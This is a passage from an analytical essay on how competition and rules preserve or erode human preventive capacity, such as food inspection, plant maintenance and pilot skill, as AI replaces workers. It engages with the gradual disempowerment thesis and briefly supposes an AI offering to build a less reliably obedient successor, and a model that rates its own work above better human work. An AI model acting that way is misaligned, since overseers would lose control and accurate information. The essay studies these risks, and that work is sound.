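| Second | The choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known | The system misses a contaminant that nobody had seen before |
| Third | People know of a feasible alternative worth more than it costs, and don't take it | The company keeps a faulty system although rehiring inspectors would save it money |

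On this view, only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it requires very restrictive conditions. Someone has to know about the better option and yet fail to profit from it. An investor who knew that a food company had cut too many inspectors could buy the company cheaply, rehire the inspectors and sell it for more.

Liebowitz and Margolis apply this reasoning to Arthur's example of two technologies that improve as more people adopt them. The first adopter gains 10 from technology A and 4 from B, so everyone picks A, although B is the better choice if more than 30 people will eventually adopt it. But someone who owned B could pay the first adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. A landowner can do much the same by offering cheap leases to the first firms in a new business district.

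Sony began selling its Betamax home video recorder in 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette that held more tape, and within months of its US launch in 1977, VHS was outselling Betamax. Sony's early lead didn't lock buyers in, probably because they could easily see which machine would record a whole football game.

A similar calculation suggests that an insurer might pay to restore food inspection. In the earlier example, rebuilding cost about $140 million in present value and prevented about $790 million of harm. An insurer that covered enough food companies to avoid 18% of that harm in claims would save slightly more than it spent, even if it paid the full cost of rebuilding.

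Under Liebowitz and Margolis's definition of third-degree path dependence, a failure to change isn't inefficient if getting everyone to agree on the change would cost more than the change is worth. That is reasonable economics, but a society could still lose its preventive capacity this way, and people would fall ill just as often as if the loss were counted as inefficient.

### Two industrial recoveries

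Du Pont began to rebuild maintenance at its chemical plants after comparing itself with its competitors. In 1991 it found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, while its plants' uptime was 10–15% lower. According to Repenning and Sterman, the company was in a capability trap.

A team led by Winston Ledet, an experienced manager, built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a role-playing exercise called the Manufacturing Game. Players who invested in maintenance saw their costs rise at first and fall later. A mechanic could play the plant manager and experience in a few hours a decline that normally takes years. About 1,200 people had attended the workshops by the end of 1992.

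At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%. At 23 comparable plants that did not take part, the time between failures rose by 5% per doubling, and costs rose by 7%. Du Pont didn't choose the participating plants at random, so they may have had keener managers to begin with, but few studies of capability traps have any comparison group.

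The programme succeeded, but one of Ledet's colleagues had worried that once the problems declined, the company would take people away from the work and the problems would return. The attention to costs that had exposed Du Pont's weakness later led to company-wide staff cuts, which limited the programme's growth, and Ledet took early retirement.

Ledet then worked with BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio. Cost-cutting in the 1980s had left it well behind other US refineries, and BP was considering selling or closing it. In 1994 an engineer, an equipment specialist and a maintenance training supervisor at the refinery championed the same approach. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and kept going.

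In January 1996 BP announced that it would sell the refinery. A few months later it said that it had found no buyer at a satisfactory price and would close it. Some of the 450 employees left, but the rest carried on with the programme. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell by three-quarters. The programme cost $320,000 a year and brought an estimated gain of $43 million a year. In July 1998 another oil company, Clark USA, agreed to buy the refinery for $215 million and keep it running.

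This is close to what Liebowitz and Margolis would predict, since the work made a neglected plant valuable enough for someone to buy. But the profit had been available for a long time. One team at Lima took two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, saving $1.5 million a year. For eight years, its members had known about the problem and how to fix it. At that rate, the refinery had wasted about $12 million while it was laying off staff to save money.

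Unlike the invented inspectorate, Lima also had staff who already had the engineering knowledge they needed, so the programme restored neglected work rather than a lost skill. The figures come mainly from industry conference papers about the programme, with no comparison refinery. A better market for refineries could also have helped the sale. Repenning and Sterman, who present both cases as successes, think escapes from the capability trap are rare.

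### What inspectors found profitable firms had missed

Firms may quite often miss savings available from prevention. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied firms in high-injury industries in California between 1996 and 2006. They compared 409 firms that safety inspectors had selected at random with 409 similar firms that inspectors had not inspected. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of workers' injury claims by 26%. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment, credit ratings or firm survival.

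The US Department of Labor's review of the same title rates the causal evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't know the full pool from which the regulator drew its random sample, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other characteristics. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible.

This is good evidence that routine visits prevent harm, as the inspectorate example assumes. It is less encouraging about competition. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. If so, competition had not led these firms to make those savings before an inspector arrived.

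One reason may be that a single firm can hardly see the benefit. A firm that normally has ten injuries a year would expect about one fewer after an inspection, while chance alone typically moves the total by about three. Detecting the difference took data from hundreds of firms. Also, if an insurer pays the claims, the firm saves money only later, through lower premiums.

There was no effect on survival. Safer firms didn't lose out to their rivals, so this kind of prevention doesn't seem to put firms at a competitive disadvantage. But they didn't noticeably gain on their rivals either, and Alchian's process can favour safer firms only if safety changes which firms grow or survive.

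### Rehiring after AI layoffs

Some employers that replaced people with AI have already changed their minds. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff union had challenged the cuts and said that call volumes were rising, and the bank admitted it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant.

A survey suggests that such reversals are common. In February 2026 Careerminds, which sells services to employers making layoffs, polled 600 human resources professionals who had laid people off in the previous year. Among organisations that had cut jobs because of AI, 32.7% had already refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and another 35.6% had refilled more than half, according to HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. The Washington Times (2026) reports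 that one in three employers spent more on restaffing than the layoffs had saved. The optimistic case predicts this sort of penalty. It came quickly, as rehiring often began within months, according to People Matters' *AI layoffs backfire as 33% of companies lose critical skills and expertise*.

The workplace data company Visier found a lower figure. It examined records for 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees return to their former employer, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). The two figures measure different things, since a company that cuts 100 posts and later fills 50 of them with newcomers has refilled half the roles without rehiring anyone it laid off. Visier also counted layoffs of every kind, and employers attributed only 4.5% of US job cuts in 2025 to AI.

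A returning employee brings back what she knew about the company's customers and machines, while a newcomer has to learn it from whoever is left. If most refilled jobs go to newcomers, a company could restore its headcount and still lack the skills it lost.

Competition hasn't stopped firms from making these cuts. Most executives say that AI hasn't made their companies more productive, yet some companies are still cutting jobs (Ma, 2026, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*). One explanation is Alchian's argument that copying others spares managers from making their own decisions, which look inexcusable if they go wrong. A chief executive who cuts staff when every competitor is doing so can at least say that she followed the industry.

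Employers can also copy each other's decisions to rebuild lost capacity. In late 2025 the research firm Forrester predicted that employers would quietly undo about half of the layoffs they had attributed to AI, according to TechSpot. But these employers are noticing the loss quickly, while the people they need are still in the job market. A firm that dismissed the last person who understood a rare hazard might not discover its mistake for fifteen years.

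### Why markets punish short-termism only occasionally

Many successful companies neglect capability, which is odd if doing so is very harmful. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) cites a survey in which 78% of senior executives admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings, and several studies in which companies that met investors' short-term expectations did better afterwards. The paper uses a model to try to explain how short-termism can be harmless most of the time and occasionally ruinous.

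A firm in the model divides its effort between earning revenue now and building capability, which erodes without investment. Managers know the best long-run split, but when revenue falls short of what investors expect, they shift effort towards earning revenue. The parameter γ measures how strongly they do this. If γ is 1 or less, capability always returns to its best level after a shock. If γ is above 1, a firm whose capability drops below a threshold falls into a capability trap.

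The threshold depends on how hard managers try to protect revenue. If a healthy firm puts half its effort into earning revenue, the model's threshold is about 7% of the best capability level when γ is 1.25, and about 38% when γ is 1.5. When γ is 2, meaning managers try to make up the whole of any shortfall caused by outside events, any fall below the best level starts the decline.

Rahmandad and colleagues simulated a firm with γ at 1.5 and gave it a temporary 25% drop in revenue. It cut investment, got through the bad period and recovered. With a 30% drop, the same firm never recovered, even after the outside pressure ended. The manager in the milder case would probably earn praise for her financial discipline, and might cut deeper in the next downturn without knowing from experience where the threshold was.

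Many managers would never face a drop large enough to ruin such a firm. If one comes every twenty years on average, a manager who stays for five years has a 77% chance of avoiding it. Meanwhile, investors who can see revenue but not capability will tend to prefer her to a more patient rival whose results are less steady.

Surviving firms can also be misleading models to copy. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins all day, once a second. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, purely by luck. Similarly, a company that has gone decades without a disaster may have prevented one, or it may just have been lucky.

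Competition could still restore capacity after a large shock, provided that some firms with spare capacity have survived until then. Suppose that firms with spare inspectors have a fifth of an industry's sales, and that the cost of those inspectors makes the firms shrink by 2% a year relative to their competitors. After twenty years without a shock, they still have 14% of the market and can expand when the others fail. If they shrink by 10% a year instead, they have only 3%. We can't tell from Rahmandad and colleagues' model which rate is more realistic, because it contains no competing firms.

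Alchian saw two further limits to competition. First, it rewards the best performers even if every firm is performing poorly, so an industry in which every firm has cut its inspectors will still have winners. Second, trial and error works only if each step is an improvement. He compares a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down before it can reach a higher one. Lima's 30% rise in maintenance costs was a step down of this kind, and its managers might well have given up if the game hadn't prepared them for it.

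### Whether keeping people in charge is a handicap

So far, rebuilding human skill has made firms more competitive, even if they were slow to notice. According to the argument for gradual disempowerment, AI will reverse this, and those who keep people involved will be outcompeted. In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, a defender of its thesis illustrated the point with two competing teams of people and AI systems. The people on team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people on team B ask for the same thing, on condition that they are sure to stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives the week. The defender expects team A to survive, but its people to have lost control.

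A critic in the discussion objected that staying in charge could put a team at very little competitive disadvantage. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, team B's AI can compete exactly as team A's does, while the people on team B decide how to use what it wins. The critic also asked why only one team should survive, since many competitors usually do.

If the systems aren't reliable, team B has to spend time making them reliable. The critic supposed that one team starts with a random lead of up to three months, and that team B pauses for a month to work on safety. The pause lowers team B's chance of finishing first from one in two to one in three. If the safety work succeeds half the time, team B has a one in six chance of winning with its people still in control. This is a serious setback for team B, but it happens only once.

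The two disagreed mainly about whether team B would lose ground once or repeatedly. A one-off delay of a month would leave it a month behind, whereas a loss of 1% a month would leave it with about 55% of team A's power after five years. The defender thought the losses would recur. Even an obedient AI might offer to build a more competitive successor that had only a 90% chance of being equally obedient. A team that accepted such an offer five times in a row would have a 59% chance of still being in control.

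Another participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One spends half on a person and half on five AI workers, while its rival spends it all on ten AI workers. If each AI worker can do everything the person does, investors will prefer the rival. The critic accepted that people might quickly lose their jobs this way, but still expected some people to keep control as owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, similarly argues that a small fraction of people would still own capital and receive income from it after wages had disappeared.

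The critic is probably right that owners can keep ownership at little expense, but that does little to preserve preventive capacity. A cannery owner can stay fully in charge after dismissing everyone who could tell whether the food was safe. She saves an inspector's monthly salary and can still give orders at almost no expense. Competition could therefore leave a few owners in control while removing both the skilled staff and most people's influence over the economy.

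For now, the evidence doesn't suggest that employing people is a handicap. Fortune (2026) reports on a study by the research firm Gartner in which companies with high returns from AI had cut their workforces at nearly the same rate as companies with low or negative returns. The companies with the largest gains used AI to make their employees more productive. This is only a correlation, and better-run companies may both get more from AI and see less need for layoffs. But if employing people were a handicap, companies that cut more jobs should have had higher returns.

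### When competition would bring people back

These cases suggest that competition restores human capacity under four conditions. The work must require people, and whoever pays to rebuild that capacity must be able to measure the benefit, receive it soon enough to care, and keep a large enough share of it.

| Case | Can the payer measure the benefit? | When does it arrive? | Who receives it? | Does it need people? |
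|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance at Lima | Yes, in breakdowns and costs | Within a few years | The refinery's owner | Yes, in the 1990s |
| Staff rehired after AI layoffs | Usually, in missed work and complaints | Often within months | The employer | For now |
| Safety at one small firm in California | Barely | After the inspection | Workers, insurers and the employer | It needed an inspector |
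| Inspection for rare food hazards | Barely | After about eight years | Mostly the public | Uncertain |

Having to wait for the benefits makes rebuilding much less attractive to investors who want high returns. The insurer who needed to save 18% of the harm discounted future money by 3% a year. An investor who wanted a 10% return would value the rebuilding costs at $107 million and the benefits at $140 million, and so would need to capture about 76% of the benefits. An insurer might conceivably capture that much if it covered most of the industry.

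The benefits of rebuilding a lost skill also tend to spread to people who haven't paid for it. A supermarket could hire retired inspectors to visit the dairies that make its cheese, since it would lose customers after an outbreak. But if rival supermarkets buy from the same dairies, they get safer cheese for nothing. A chain whose dairies supplied no one else would have a stronger reason to pay, and the skill might then survive in private companies even if the public inspectorate had lost it. The inspectorate isn't under the same competitive pressure, because it doesn't go bankrupt when it fails and no investor can buy it, repair it and sell it.

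The need for human workers may be changing fastest, but for now some employers find that they need them. The Washington Times reports that after job cuts, smaller teams in some organisations struggled to maintain their standards of work, oversight and customer service. In another Gartner survey, covered by Fortune, about a third of business leaders expected AI to help people make decisions but not to make them independently. Such employers have a commercial reason to keep skilled people, though executives' expectations of AI are weak evidence of how well it could inspect a cannery.

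A company could easily misjudge when it no longer needs its staff. A model that scores well on standard tests might do worse at the company's own work. If the model also rated its own output above better work by people, the company would be unwise to ask it whether to bring staff back.

As models improve, human checks could stop being worth their cost to a company. Suppose a check costs $10 per decision, and the company's software makes a $5,000 mistake in one decision out of 400. A reviewer who catches every mistake saves an average of $12.50 per check, so checking pays. If better software makes the same mistake only once in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer saves $5 per check, and a company that keeps checking everything spends an average of $5 more per decision than a competitor that stops. The software might also make a mistake every twenty years that costs the public $100 million, but the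 company has no commercial reason to count that unless it would have to pay.

If models come to match skilled people at most work, competition could still restore prevention. The owner of a refinery like Lima would pay for pumps that last 58 months and wouldn't mind whether mechanics or machines maintained them. Some kinds of prevention might become better and cheaper than ever. But competition would no longer pressure that owner to keep people who could tell whether the system was working. An insurer or a large customer might still insist on a few human inspectors to guard against software faults, if it worried enough about a failure that had never happened.

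## Whether rules can protect prevention and human skill

A public inspectorate faces little of the competition that pushes some firms to rebuild, but a legislature could forbid its director to move routine inspectors to outbreak work, or require her to keep some people who can inspect a cannery without software. The fourth premise implies that such rules won't hold, because the politicians who write them face pressure from the same crises as the director.

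### Six proposals

Sahoo argues that ordinary safeguards fail because they depend on the capacity they are supposed to protect. A register for challenging AI decisions, for example, needs staff to maintain it and auditors who understand the system. As those people leave, the register becomes less useful just when the public needs it more. Sahoo proposes four rules that would deliberately make government less efficient. Moon and Boudreaux, whose RAND model represents which groups can decide an outcome, recommend two more. Neither paper discusses the drawbacks of these rules in detail, so some of those given below are inferences.

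| Proposal | What it would block | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention budgets that only a supermajority can change (Sahoo) | Crises taking money and staff from prevention | Money stays in prevention when an emergency may need it more |
| Some major decisions reserved for human deliberation (Sahoo) | People losing judgment because they no longer use it | Slower decisions, and sometimes worse ones |
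| Separate forums on values for different regions, sectors and generations (Sahoo) | AI systems pursuing values that people no longer hold | People's time, with no obvious way to settle disputes between forums |
| Barriers between economic, political and cultural power (Sahoo) | Loss of influence in one area spreading to the others | Limits on investment and on companies' political speech |
| Minimum human participation in high-stakes decisions (Moon and Boudreaux) | AI replacing people or outvoting them | Salaries and delay |
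| Tests of whether an organisation could return to human decisions (Moon and Boudreaux) | A loss that nobody notices until it is too late | Staff who maintain skills the organisation rarely uses |

Sahoo openly accepts these inefficiencies, arguing that people should make some decisions because a society that stops deliberating forgets how to, "not because humans are better optimizers". The barriers would be the hardest of the six to introduce. In the United States, limits on corporate political speech would conflict with the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling, which protects companies' independent political spending.

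In Sahoo's simulations, protected budgets alone delay the point of no return from about 18 years to about 38. The model leaves out money, so real attempts to protect prevention are better evidence. However, none of the cases below had the constitutional protection Sahoo wants.

### A US fund that Congress kept raiding

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, created the Prevention and Public Health Fund and gave it a permanent appropriation. Public health groups had wanted money for prevention that didn't depend on Congress's annual spending decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024), a Senate committee had proposed $80 billion over ten years. The final law provided $15 billion, rising from $500 million in 2010 to $2 billion a year from 2015.

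The fund has never received $2 billion in a year. Congress has amended it five times, mostly to offset the cost of something else. Under the original law, the fund would have distributed $23 billion from 2010 to 2023, but it distributed $12.3 billion, or 53% of that. Yeager describes two of the cuts in *Cuts to Prevention and Public Health Fund Puts CDC Programs at Risk*. Congress diverted $750 million to children's health insurance in December 2017 and cut another $1.35 billion the following February.

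The executive branch also used the fund for other purposes when, in 2013, the health secretary spent $454 million, nearly half of that year's money, on helping people enrol in health insurance. Her department argued that insured people get more screenings and better control of chronic disease, so enrolment counted as prevention. The argument has some merit, which shows how hard it is to protect a budget for something as broad as "prevention". Both supporters and opponents of the fund objected, and since 2014 Congress has decided where the money goes.

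Even the money that reached public health may have added little to its total funding. Most of the fund goes to the CDC, whose main budget, adjusted for inflation, stayed at or below its 2010 level through 2023. A legislature can give an agency protected money and then cut its ordinary budget by a similar amount. Figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) fit this pattern. In 2026 the CDC's share of the fund rose by $212 million, its ordinary appropriation fell by $232 million, and its main public health budget ended up $21 million lower.

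Still, the CDC's budget might have fallen further without the fund. The White House's 2027 budget request would abolish the fund. A CDC budget table shows that immunisation would get ordinary annual funding instead, and $50 million more than before. But a $160 million grant to states for preventive health, which comes entirely from the fund, would disappear.

Protecting an agency's budget also doesn't protect its staff. Congress kept the CDC's budget roughly flat in 2026, yet by May the agency had about 3,600 fewer staff than in late 2024, a fall of roughly 28%, according to Trust for America's Health. By then the administration had also terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion unspent.

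Congress responded by tightening the rules in its 2026 spending law, which makes the amounts for individual CDC programmes legally binding and requires 60 days' notice before the health department moves a programme out of the agency. The law also directs the department to support the staffing it needs to meet its legal duties. The staffing rule comes closest to protecting capacity itself, but officials can argue about how many people a duty requires.

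The 2018 wildfire funding law instead gave firefighting its own money so that it would take less from other programs. That may be easier to sustain politically, since voters will always want fires put out.

### A Welsh duty with little force behind it

Without setting any money aside, Wales has tried to change how public bodies make decisions. Its 2015 Well-being of Future Generations Act now covers 56 public bodies, including councils and health boards. Each must set long-term objectives, take all reasonable steps to meet them, and consider how to stop problems occurring or getting worse. The Act also created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise these bodies and review what they do.

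The Commissioner has little power to make anyone comply. According to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, the office's strongest tool is a formal review. Public bodies have to cooperate and respond to the recommendations, but they don't have to carry them out. Only one Commissioner, Sophie Howe, has used this power, and she did so twice. She told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough, but that reviews are expensive. An accounting change now prevents the office from saving money for them, and its budget comes from the government it may need to criticise. The economist Calvin Jones put that budget at £1.6 million a year, to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

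Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) found that, after ten years, the Act had changed conversations and some decisions but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some bodies had given the Act little or no explicit thought, and the health system had the furthest to go. Spending on children in care rose by 74% in real terms between 2014-15 and 2023-24, while councils' core funding fell slightly. The BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* reports that preventive funding had been cut while the health service struggled with acute care, which the Commissioner called "an act of collective self-sabotage".

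These trends don't prove that the Act failed. The pandemic and high inflation would have put pressure on Welsh services under any law, and nobody knows how much worse prevention would have fared without this one. There are also modest signs of progress. All 13 of the local boards that coordinate public services are now working on climate risk assessments, up from about half before the Commissioner's 2025 report, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). The assessments don't themselves prevent damage from hazards such as floods, but they give people a basis for planning.

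The Commissioner has asked for ring-fenced prevention money that grows over time. The Welsh Government refused, arguing that councils want freedom over their budgets and that prevention is hard to isolate because it should influence every decision. The committee didn't accept the second argument. The government has a point that prevention is hard to define, as the American insurance money showed. But if prevention has no budget line of its own, it is very hard to notice when a council cuts it.

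### Pilots who must still fly by hand

Keeping people present isn't enough to keep them skilled. Large passenger aircraft already meet a strict version of Moon and Boudreaux's participation rule, since regulators require two pilots in the cockpit, but pilots can still lose practice if the autopilot does most of the flying.

Two crashes in 2009 drew attention to pilots' fading skill. The captain of a Colgan Air flight reacted wrongly to a stall warning near Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. A few months later, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Fatigue, poor training and confusing instruments also contributed to one or the other, so fading skill alone doesn't explain either crash.

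The families of the Colgan victims lobbied Congress, which ordered better pilot training in 2010. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to encourage hand flying in suitable conditions, after flight data had shown an increase in manual handling errors. Its European counterpart issued similar advice that year. Neither document was binding, but a separate FAA rule from November 2013 required US airlines to train pilots in simulators by 2019 on stalls, unreliable speed readings and hand-flown arrivals.

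There is little direct evidence that any of this improved pilots' skills. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, so it couldn't tell whether its advice had changed anything. US airlines went almost sixteen years after the Colgan crash without another accident that killed as many people. But crew rest rules, pilot hiring standards and safety reporting also changed in those years, and accidents on that scale were already rare.

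The simulator rule is still a better model for an inspectorate than the advice to encourage hand flying. An airline can claim to follow the advice without changing anything, but the rule requires pilots to recover from a stall in a simulator while an instructor watches.

### The Navy goes back to the stars

The US Navy phased out celestial navigation for its officers by the mid-2000s. An officer with a sextant, which measures the height of the sun or a star above the horizon, can usually locate a ship to within a mile or two. GPS locates it to within a few metres and requires no arithmetic. The Navy brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011, and in 2015 the Naval Academy resumed teaching its students the basics.

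The Navy did this because its leaders worried that an enemy could jam GPS signals or attack the computers that use them, not because an accident had forced it to. The skill was also easy to restore, because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it and international standards still require officers on merchant ships to learn it. In the model of capacity with a threshold, the Navy was rebuilding from well above zero.

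It is unknown whether the Navy's officers could cross an ocean this way in a war. The academy's new lessons lasted only a few hours, which is probably not enough to make anyone good at the method. Restoring one skill also did little for seamanship in general. In 2017, two Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed 17 sailors, and the Navy's reviews blamed failures of basic seamanship and training, among other things.

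### Waste, repeal and false legitimacy

One objection to protected budgets is that if a prevention office does useless work, the public has to keep paying for it indefinitely because ministers can't cut it. A budget that only a supermajority can change would also lock in one generation's view of which dangers matter, which is close to the problem that Sahoo's forums on values should solve.

The cost depends on how many jobs the rule protects. Keeping ten inspectors to check the software would protect only 5% of the original 200 jobs. The inspectorate could test these inspectors by hiding hazards in some plants, and replace those who kept missing the hazards. This wouldn't work for every kind of prevention, since nobody can stage a financial crisis to test a bank supervisor, though an examiner could test the supervisor with the records of a past one.

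Repeal is a more serious problem, because a legislature that neglects prevention can remove the protection with the same kind of vote that created it. A stronger rule may also attract more opposition. Witnesses told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that Israel once had a commissioner for future generations who could delay legislation, and that this power led to the post being abolished after a single term. Welsh supporters of a weak commissioner can reasonably cite the fact that the Welsh post still exists.

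A supermajority requirement helps, but not always when it matters most. California's constitution has guaranteed schools a minimum level of funding since 1988, but the legislature can suspend the guarantee for a year by a two-thirds vote. It has done so three times, always when the state was short of money. However, the state must then restore funding as its revenue recovers. A similar rule could let the director of an inspectorate borrow inspectors during an outbreak but require her to return them by a fixed date.

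Even a law that Congress can easily change has some value, because changing it takes a public decision. The director in the original example never had to announce that she was cutting routine inspection. Someone who wants to cut the US prevention fund has to put the cut in a bill, where the fund's defenders can see it. Trust for America's Health's *Support for Prevention and Public Health Fund Remains Strong* (2025) reports that more than 200 organisations urged Congress to support the fund that year. The fund's defenders haven't prevented every cut, but it has survived several repeal attempts.

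Sahoo raises a subtler objection, called "legitimacy laundering". Suppose a ministry lets citizens challenge its software's decisions, publishes every challenge and appoints auditors to review them. The procedure looks fair, so people accept more delegation. They may not notice that the auditors are also AI systems, or that hardly any challenge succeeds. On this view, a right to object could leave people with less control than they would have without it, because they would at least be angry if they had no way to object.

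Sahoo offers no data on this, but milder versions occur. Participants in the Welsh committee's inquiry often described public consultations as tokenistic, and the Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which public bodies use the Act's language while undermining its aims. Australia's Robodebt scheme is evidence for both sides. The government kept it running for two years after losing at a tribunal, but removing people's right to appeal would have helped it last even longer.

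An auditor could test the right to challenge decisions by challenging 100 that she already knows are wrong. If reviewers reverse 80 of them, the right is worth having, but if they reverse only two, the ministry should stop citing it as a safeguard. This is a better check than the overall success rate, which can be low even when the right works, since most challenges to a good system should fail.

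### What helped the rules that lasted

A visible accident clearly helped in aviation, where bereaved families kept up the pressure on Congress for years. But the Navy acted without one, so an accident isn't essential. Its ships would be in danger if GPS failed, so its leaders had their own reason to pay for a backup. By contrast, future generations in Wales can't vote, lobby or take a health board to court, and the Commissioner who acts for them can't make anyone comply.

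Professional standards may matter more than either. Merchant officers kept learning to use a sextant because they needed it to qualify, whatever their shipping company thought of it. No single employer can quietly drop a licensing requirement to save money. The requirement also creates steady work for teachers. Professions can abuse this power by protecting skills that nobody needs, so someone outside the profession should review the required skills from time to time.

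These are only two cases of protected skill, and both are unusually favourable. Pilots and naval officers already had demanding qualifications, and researchers are more likely to hear about skills that somebody saved than about those that disappeared. Still, the cases suggest a rule for the inspectorate. To keep a licence, some inspectors would have to find hidden hazards every year without the software, in front of an examiner from outside the agency. This would combine a participation rule with Moon and Boudreaux's test of reversibility, and inspectors couldn't satisfy it with paperwork alone. The legislature would be most likely to pass the rule soon after an outbreak, but it would have to act while some inspectors could still set the exam.

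## From one institution to a whole society

The fifth premise is that so many institutions lose their capacity at the same time that people are disempowered, and that this disempowerment lasts. The evidence on the earlier premises comes mostly from single agencies and firms, so it can't settle either point. But scholars have long studied how whole states decay.

### Why states have decayed

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that interest groups, such as cartels, trade unions and professional associations, accumulate over decades in stable societies because they are hard to organise but rarely disband. Most gain more by fighting for a larger share of the country's income than by helping that income grow. A group that earns 1% of national income bears only about 1% of any damage it does to the economy, so it can profit from a protective rule that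 costs the country nearly a hundred times what the group gains.

Olson thought that defeat or upheaval could clear these groups away. This was how he explained why West Germany and Japan, where dictatorship and occupation had destroyed many of the old organisations, grew so much faster than Britain after 1945. Part of the difference was surely recovery from wartime destruction. Britain also weakened many of its own interest groups in the 1980s without losing a war.

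In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter attributed collapse to the way societies solve problems. They add officials, soldiers, rules and specialists, all of which cost money to maintain. They tend to use the cheapest solutions first, so each addition achieves less than the one before. Eventually a society spends so much on upkeep that it has little left for the next drought or invasion. The later Roman Empire, for example, taxed its farmers heavily to pay for an army that no longer brought home much plunder.

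The political scientist Francis Fukuyama gave two causes of political decay in *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014). People keep an institution after the circumstances it suited have changed, or well-connected groups capture it for their own benefit. One of his main examples is the US Forest Service, which began as a model of expert administration. On this account, its policy of putting out every fire was a sign of decay long before firefighting dominated its budget.

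These explanations imply different remedies. An inspectorate in a capability trap needs more staff for prevention, but a government that created another inspectorate after every missed hazard would be adding the kind of complexity Tainter warned against.

### Whether states weaken with age

If decay builds up over time, older states should be more likely to end. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states* with survival analysis, the statistical method used to study how long patients live or machines run. They analysed 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. A second database of 291 political entities gave similar results, the website Resilience reports.

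The rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found is fairly persuasive, because a common statistical problem works in the opposite direction. Weak states tend to end early, leaving sturdier ones, so the average risk should fall with age even if no individual state changes. For example, if half of all states have a 1% risk of ending each year and half have a 0.2% risk, the average is 0.6% at first but only about 0.33% among those that survive for 200 years. This sorting could, however, help explain why the risk later levels off. *The vulnerability of aging states* notes that this leveling off allowed some states to last for millennia.

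The study measures survival, though, not competence. According to the research centre CSER, the strictest version of the dataset counts a state as ended if it lost its sovereignty for more than 25 years. A well-run state could count as ended because it had a stronger neighbour. Skills can also outlive a state. China's Mongol rulers revived the civil service examinations in 1315, about forty years after the last ones under the Song dynasty, and the system lasted until 1905.

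Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the growing risk, including environmental damage, complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at others' expense. Tainter and Olson could each find some support in that list, but data on how long states lasted can't show which cause mattered most. Not every kind of political system ages in the same way, either. *Cliophysics*, a study of political instability in modern Africa, found that in many countries the risk of a change of regime was high at first, fell, and rose again later.

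### What used to end the decay

After decay on this scale, somebody else has usually taken over. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates agrarian states in Europe, Asia and Africa. About 30% of the simulated states collapse from internal pressures, and growing neighbours annex the rest. All of the largest empires collapse internally, since few rivals are strong enough to invade them.

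Some states also recovered. Scheffer told the University of Exeter that certain societies had to reinvent themselves to survive their crises, and then lasted much longer. The United States did something similar on a smaller scale. In 1883, two years after a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield, Congress began replacing political patronage in federal jobs with competitive examinations.

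For the fifth premise to hold, something would have to prevent both replacement and recovery. This could happen if every country lost the same capacity at about the same time. If ten countries each have an independent 20% chance of losing the ability to inspect food, the chance that all ten lose it is about one in ten million. If all ten buy the same software and lay off their inspectors for the same reasons, the chance could be close to 20%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that dependence on shared AI models and infrastructure could make failures correlated.

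A rival country also has to have kept the human influence that the declining country lost. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the strongest economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least power. Being conquered or outcompeted by one of those countries would not help people regain influence. Tainter thought modern states could no longer collapse one at a time, because a neighbour would absorb or prop up any that failed, so he expected any future collapse to be global.

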